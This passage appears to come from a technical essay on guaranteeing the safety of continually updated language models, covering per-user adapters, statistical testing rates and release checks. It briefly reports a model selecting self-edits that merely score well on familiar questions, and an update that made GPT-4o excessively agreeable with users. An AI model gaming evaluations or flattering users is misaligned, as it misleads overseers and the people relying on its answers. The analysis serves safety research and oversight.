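The complete answer is still nonlinear because each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next one. Suppose the words "yes" and "no" have scores of 2.00 and 1.99. An update that raises the second score by 0.02 makes "no" the preferred word, which may change everything after it. A proof based on the linear scores would have to account for this feedback through the whole answer and then the user's response. It would also need evidence that the frozen features can represent the desired behaviour.

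Small adapters in earlier layers are more flexible but do not restore linearity, as the LoRA example showed. They can still make updates easier to contain and reverse. *WASP* (2026) describes a method that generates an adapter for each user from successive conversations. Before processing a new conversation, it blends the user's stored state Z with a fixed starting state Z⁽⁰⁾:

(1 − Λ)Z⁽⁰⁾ + ΛZ,

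where Λ is a learned gate. This is leakage towards a prior in discrete steps. If Λ is 0.9 and new conversations add nothing, a tenth of the stored state's difference from the start remains after about 22 updates.

The method also updates only when the conversations differ enough from the current adapter's predictions, much like a dead zone. These features can reduce drift and unnecessary changes. But a stability guarantee would need bounds on how much each new conversation can add to the state and on how much the resulting adapter can affect the answers. The rank-1 misbehaviour experiments show that making an adapter small does not automatically bound its effect on the answers.

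### Guarantees on measured outputs

A developer could check the model's behaviour instead of trying to define good weights. The controller by Saccani and colleagues takes a related approach by limiting the network's gain instead of its weights.

To apply the theorem to a language model, developers would need a numerical state that includes the relevant effects on users and software, a model that predicts this state, and a bound on how strongly the state reacts to the language model's outputs. The theorem also assumes that the system is already stable without updates. These requirements might be realistic for a model that adjusts a well-understood machine, but nobody has established them for open-ended conversation.

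Testing can provide a more limited statistical guarantee. If a developer draws 3,000 independent test prompts from the same distribution as users' prompts, and the model gives no harmful answers, the developer can be about 95 per cent confident that the rate of harmful answers is at most one per thousand.

Frequent updates require more testing. A new version every five hours means about 1,750 versions a year. To keep the chance of accepting even one version that exceeds the failure limit below 5 per cent over the whole year, the developer would need about 10,500 fresh prompts per version. Automated tests can run that many, but the grader must recognize every harmful answer, and the test prompts must keep up with changes in how people use the model.

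Fresh test data matter because a model can select an edit that happens to do well on familiar questions. In the protocol behind their best result, Fan and colleagues tested each final edit once on practice problems the model could not otherwise use, then let the model submit or withdraw the edit. They measured the result on 490 separate problems. This measurement is good evidence of better maths performance, but it does not test other behaviour, such as whether the edited model gives harmful advice.

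The GPT-4o update had also passed its main checks. OpenAI reported that the standard evaluations looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific release test for excessive agreement. It launched the update anyway and began withdrawing it three days later.
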